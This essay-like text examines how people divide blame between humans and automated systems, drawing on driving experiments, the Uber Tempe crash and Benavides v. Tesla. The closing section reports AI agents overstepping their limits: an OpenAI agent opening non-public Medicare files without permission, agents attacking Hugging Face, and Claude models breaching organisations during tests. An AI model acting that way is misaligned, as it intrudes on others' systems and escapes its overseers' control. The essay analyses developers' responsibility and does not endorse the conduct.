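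- In a *bad intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course, but the backup driver swerves and hits someone.
- In a *missed intervention*, the main driver is heading for someone, and the backup driver does nothing, although swerving would have hurt nobody.

In the first study, 786 Americans read one story of each kind and rated both drivers from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death. The answers to the two questions were so similar that the researchers combined them into one score. When the backup driver intervened wrongly and swerved into someone, people blamed a machine about as much as a human, with scores of 84 and 87.

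After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, the average ratings were as follows.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine that drove at the pedestrian scored 57 when its backup was a person and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both cases.

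Whether the person was driving or watching mattered much less. A person scored 78 for driving at the pedestrian and 73 for failing to correct a machine that did. The gap may be smaller than omission bias would suggest because a backup driver's role includes a duty to step in, and because the main driver's mistake in these stories is keeping the car on its track, which looks rather like an omission too.

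People also blamed the human drivers about as much when their partner was a machine as when it was another human, but they blamed the machine less because a person was involved.

It isn't clear why. Participants thought the human and machine drivers were equally competent, so they weren't excusing the machine for being a bad driver. Perhaps a free human choice seems a better explanation of a death than a malfunction does. Participants were quite willing to blame a machine that had made the only mistake, but this would fit the explanation if people make this comparison only when both drivers are at fault.

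### How large is the difference?

The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), reports five studies of missed interventions. In all five, people blamed the human driver more than the machine, but the size of the gap varied widely.

- It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies.
- It was 3.6 points in a study of dilemmas, in which the car stayed on course and killed five pedestrians when it could have swerved and killed one.
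- It was 10.7 points when the story looked like a newspaper article.
- It was 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article.

The 2018 preprint found no significant difference in the dilemma study. The published analysis excluded the participants who had rated the car's programmer, and it found a small but statistically significant difference. We should therefore be cautious about this result. In any case, it is hard to say that a driver makes a mistake by refusing to swerve into someone who was safe.

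The two newspaper studies had the same design, but the larger one's result is more important because the smaller one's participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the larger study, which sampled Americans in general, the human scored about 68.5 and the machine about 66. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards car manufacturers and that the public will put too little pressure on them to improve their cars. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for this worry, although it might matter more in a close case.

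Later studies suggest that blame depends on the arrangement between the person and the machine. In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) asked 321 British residents and a separate representative sample of 1,042 about driving and air traffic control. Participants blamed the AI more than the human when the AI was a mere tool or the manager. They blamed the human more only when the AI was a "trainee". This makes sense, since we expect someone who lets a trainee do the work to supervise it.

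In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied people and machines when neither supervised the other. Across three studies with 628 participants, blame depended on which had broken a norm, not on which was human. Together, these results suggest that people blame a human more because the human is supposed to be in charge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the first Awad study a machine that was supposed to correct a human driver scored only 53 when it failed to.

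### Drivers with little time to react

The backup driver in those stories could have swerved. Real supervisors often have much less chance to prevent a crash, so we might expect people to blame them less.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), using a story about a driver called Robyn. Her car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and prompts her to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. Each of the 238 participants in the analysis read one of five versions of the story. In one, Robyn is watching the road carefully. In the other four, she has been looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

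Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and so less able to take over, but they did not hold her less responsible when they thought she was less able. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points below her and the car about 65 points below her, according to the model's estimates. They rated Robyn about 10 points higher when she was distracted than when she was attentive, and they did not shift any blame to the car or its maker when her mind had merely wandered.

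Blaming Robyn is reasonable if she was reading the news, because, like the guard who fell asleep at his screens, she was unable to act because of her own choice. It is harder to justify blaming her as much for thinking about dinner, which she may not have noticed herself doing. The study couldn't rule out a small difference in blame between deliberate and accidental distraction, but any difference was probably no more than about ten points.

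According to the study's title, these drivers couldn't reasonably avoid their crashes, but the stories don't include this or how many seconds Robyn had. Someone who read that she was paying full attention could reasonably suppose that she had a chance to avoid the crash. The researchers also asked only how "responsible" each party was, and they meant this to cover causal, moral, legal and role responsibility. A participant who gave Robyn 80 may partly have meant that watching the car was her job. Many written comments were about what she had agreed to do, and some mentioned the car's manual.

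Still, people take some account of how much control the human had. In McManus, Mesick and Rutchick's *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, participants redirected blame to others as the human became less involved in the harm. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted blame to the vehicle or its maker when the person inside could not override it. So people seem to care much more about whether a driver has controls to override the vehicle than about whether she has time to use them.

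People may be blamed for what a car does even if it has no steering wheel. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) concluded that people hold users of fully automated cars responsible because users should foresee what might happen, not because they seem to have control. That is a reasonable ground for blaming someone who sends out a car he knows is faulty, but a poor one for blaming a passenger who believed, as regulators did, that the car was safe.

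### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites the idea to explain why operators may be blamed disproportionately.

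If an operator is a crumple zone, he had little control, he gets more blame than he deserves, and someone else gets less as a result. The experiments with Robyn support the claim about excessive blame, at least for drivers whose minds wandered. They don't show that any blame shifted from the manufacturer to her. In the first Awad study, the machine's rating fell when it had a human partner, but the human's didn't rise. Blame isn't a fixed amount, so one party can get less without another getting more.

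When a court divides compensation, the shares must add up to 100%. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to a harm. In one case, a fraudster used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told all participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and had them divide the fault again without it.

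Participants often moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the user or even the victim, rather than to the company, which might seem the obvious choice. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. The range is too wide to say whether this was usual. But it is a clear example of people moving blame from a machine to a human because they had to put it somewhere, and it could leave a victim with less money.

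Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, the victim could collect all the compensation due to him from any one of them, even if a jury gave that party only a small share of the fault. This seems sensible, since a victim shouldn't lose out because the user the jury mainly blamed has no money. The remedy wouldn't help much if the jury moved the AI's share of the fault to the victim.

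The opposite worry is that people will blame the machine and let its makers off, and the evidence for this is also mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who put a lot of blame on both developers and users when an AI system made a harmful decision. Participants who thought it made no sense to blame a machine didn't blame it, while the others blamed it about as much as they blamed the developers and users.

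### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents in the United States, found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

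The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also made its system wait a second before any emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had turned off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The system didn't sound a warning until a fraction of a second before the car hit her.

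Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder. It had stopped putting two people in each test car, so nobody else was there to notice that she wasn't watching. Its managers could have checked recordings of their drivers but rarely did. *What's my role?* (2024) says that Uber underestimated automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a system they have come to trust. The paper argues that the safety driver had a greater burden because other people failed to do their jobs properly.

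The Board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

Vasquez faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

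Vasquez had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests, because she could have looked at the road. Her case differs from that of a driver who gets half a second's warning after hours of careful watching. Her failure was serious, and her employer's bad decisions don't excuse it. Probation seems fairly lenient for a failure that contributed to a death.

But Elish's idea does fit the contrast between Vasquez and Uber. Uber was also a supervisor that didn't watch. Its managers seldom looked at their recordings of the person they relied on to prevent crashes, and they had months to fix this, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had to save Herzberg. It is troubling that only Vasquez faced criminal charges, though this doesn't prove that anyone charged her to protect Uber. It is usually easier to show that one person ignored the road than that a company committed a crime.

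### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide how much of this was Tesla's fault. In August 2025 it put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

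0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury blamed the human more than the manufacturer, as we would expect from the experiments. But McGee did more than fail to supervise. While searching for his phone, he had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from controlling the car's speed. That makes him a poor example of someone who barely controlled the car, and two thirds of the fault doesn't seem too much for him.

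The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the fear that juries will let manufacturers off. The jury rejected Tesla's argument that McGee alone was to blame. It set punitive damages at more than four times Tesla's share of the compensation, so it evidently thought Tesla had behaved very badly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. The jury in this case blamed the driver more and still punished the manufacturer severely, though one verdict can't show what most juries will do.

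### When the developer is the supervisor

The company that runs an AI agent is often the only one able to watch it. If the agent does something harmful, there may be no driver or guard to take the blame.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI can be blamed for three things, and each needs a different argument.

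The agent carried out the *intrusion*, possibly without anyone at OpenAI wanting it or knowing about it. But the company chose to run the agent. Like the man who releases a dangerous dog in a station, OpenAI is to blame if it had good reason to expect that an agent might go somewhere without permission but didn't take reasonable precautions. If its precautions were good and the failure was unforeseeable, it deserves much less blame, though it may still owe Australia an apology and help repairing any damage.

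*Not noticing* was an unwitting omission. The company had a role duty to keep track of its own agent, so it can't say that watching wasn't its job, as the stranger with his headphones on can. It also has fewer excuses than a tired guard, whose mind wanders after half an hour, because it can store records, search them with software and employ more people to check. How much blame it deserves depends on whether reasonable checks would have found the intrusion sooner. They might not have if the agent's visit looked like millions of ordinary ones.

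Blame also depends on what the company already knew. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were likely responsible, which gave it a strong reason to search its records for similar cases. Failing to notice the Medicare intrusion in June is therefore easier to excuse than failing to look for it in late July would be.

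Other developers have also been slow to find such breaches. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, although the tests went back to April. This suggests that watching agents is difficult, but the difficulty is not much of an excuse, because a company that can't tell what its agents are doing has a reason to run fewer of them.

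*Not telling* the government is the easiest of the three to judge. OpenAI's silence became a knowing omission once it learned of the problem, and it lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August that was. Sending a private message to the people who run the portal would have taken very little effort, and they were the ones who could check the files and stop it from happening again. OpenAI's agent had also created the problem, so the company had a stronger duty to speak than a stranger who noticed it.

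The best excuse for waiting would be that the company needed to find out what had happened, since an early report may be wrong and a false alarm can waste a government's time. But the company could still have said that it was investigating, just as a traveller who sees smoke on a platform can press the alarm before finding the fire. The excuse might justify a few days of silence, but it would be hard to justify five weeks that way.

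The delay may turn out to have made no difference, because nobody else used the same weakness and the files harmed no one. OpenAI would then not be responsible for any further harm, but it would still be at fault, just as the stranger is still at fault when someone else presses another alarm.

Disclosing the intrusion late also doesn't make OpenAI responsible for it if it wasn't already, because the agent had opened the files weeks before the company found out in August. OpenAI was in a similar position to the guard's superior who hears about a beating the next morning, except that the superior could only punish the guard, while OpenAI could still help the victim protect itself.

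The duty to warn is less clear when the danger comes from a customer. Suppose an AI company's staff read a conversation in which a user describes how he will attack someone on a platform. The company hasn't created this danger, unless its system encouraged him. Many people describe violence they don't intend to commit, and sending the police to their homes can harm them. So the staff could be right to stay silent about a vague threat, even if the user later attacked somebody. But if he named the victim and the day, and they believed him, they would be in nearly the same position as the stranger beside the alarm, except that they could raise it before anyone got hurt.
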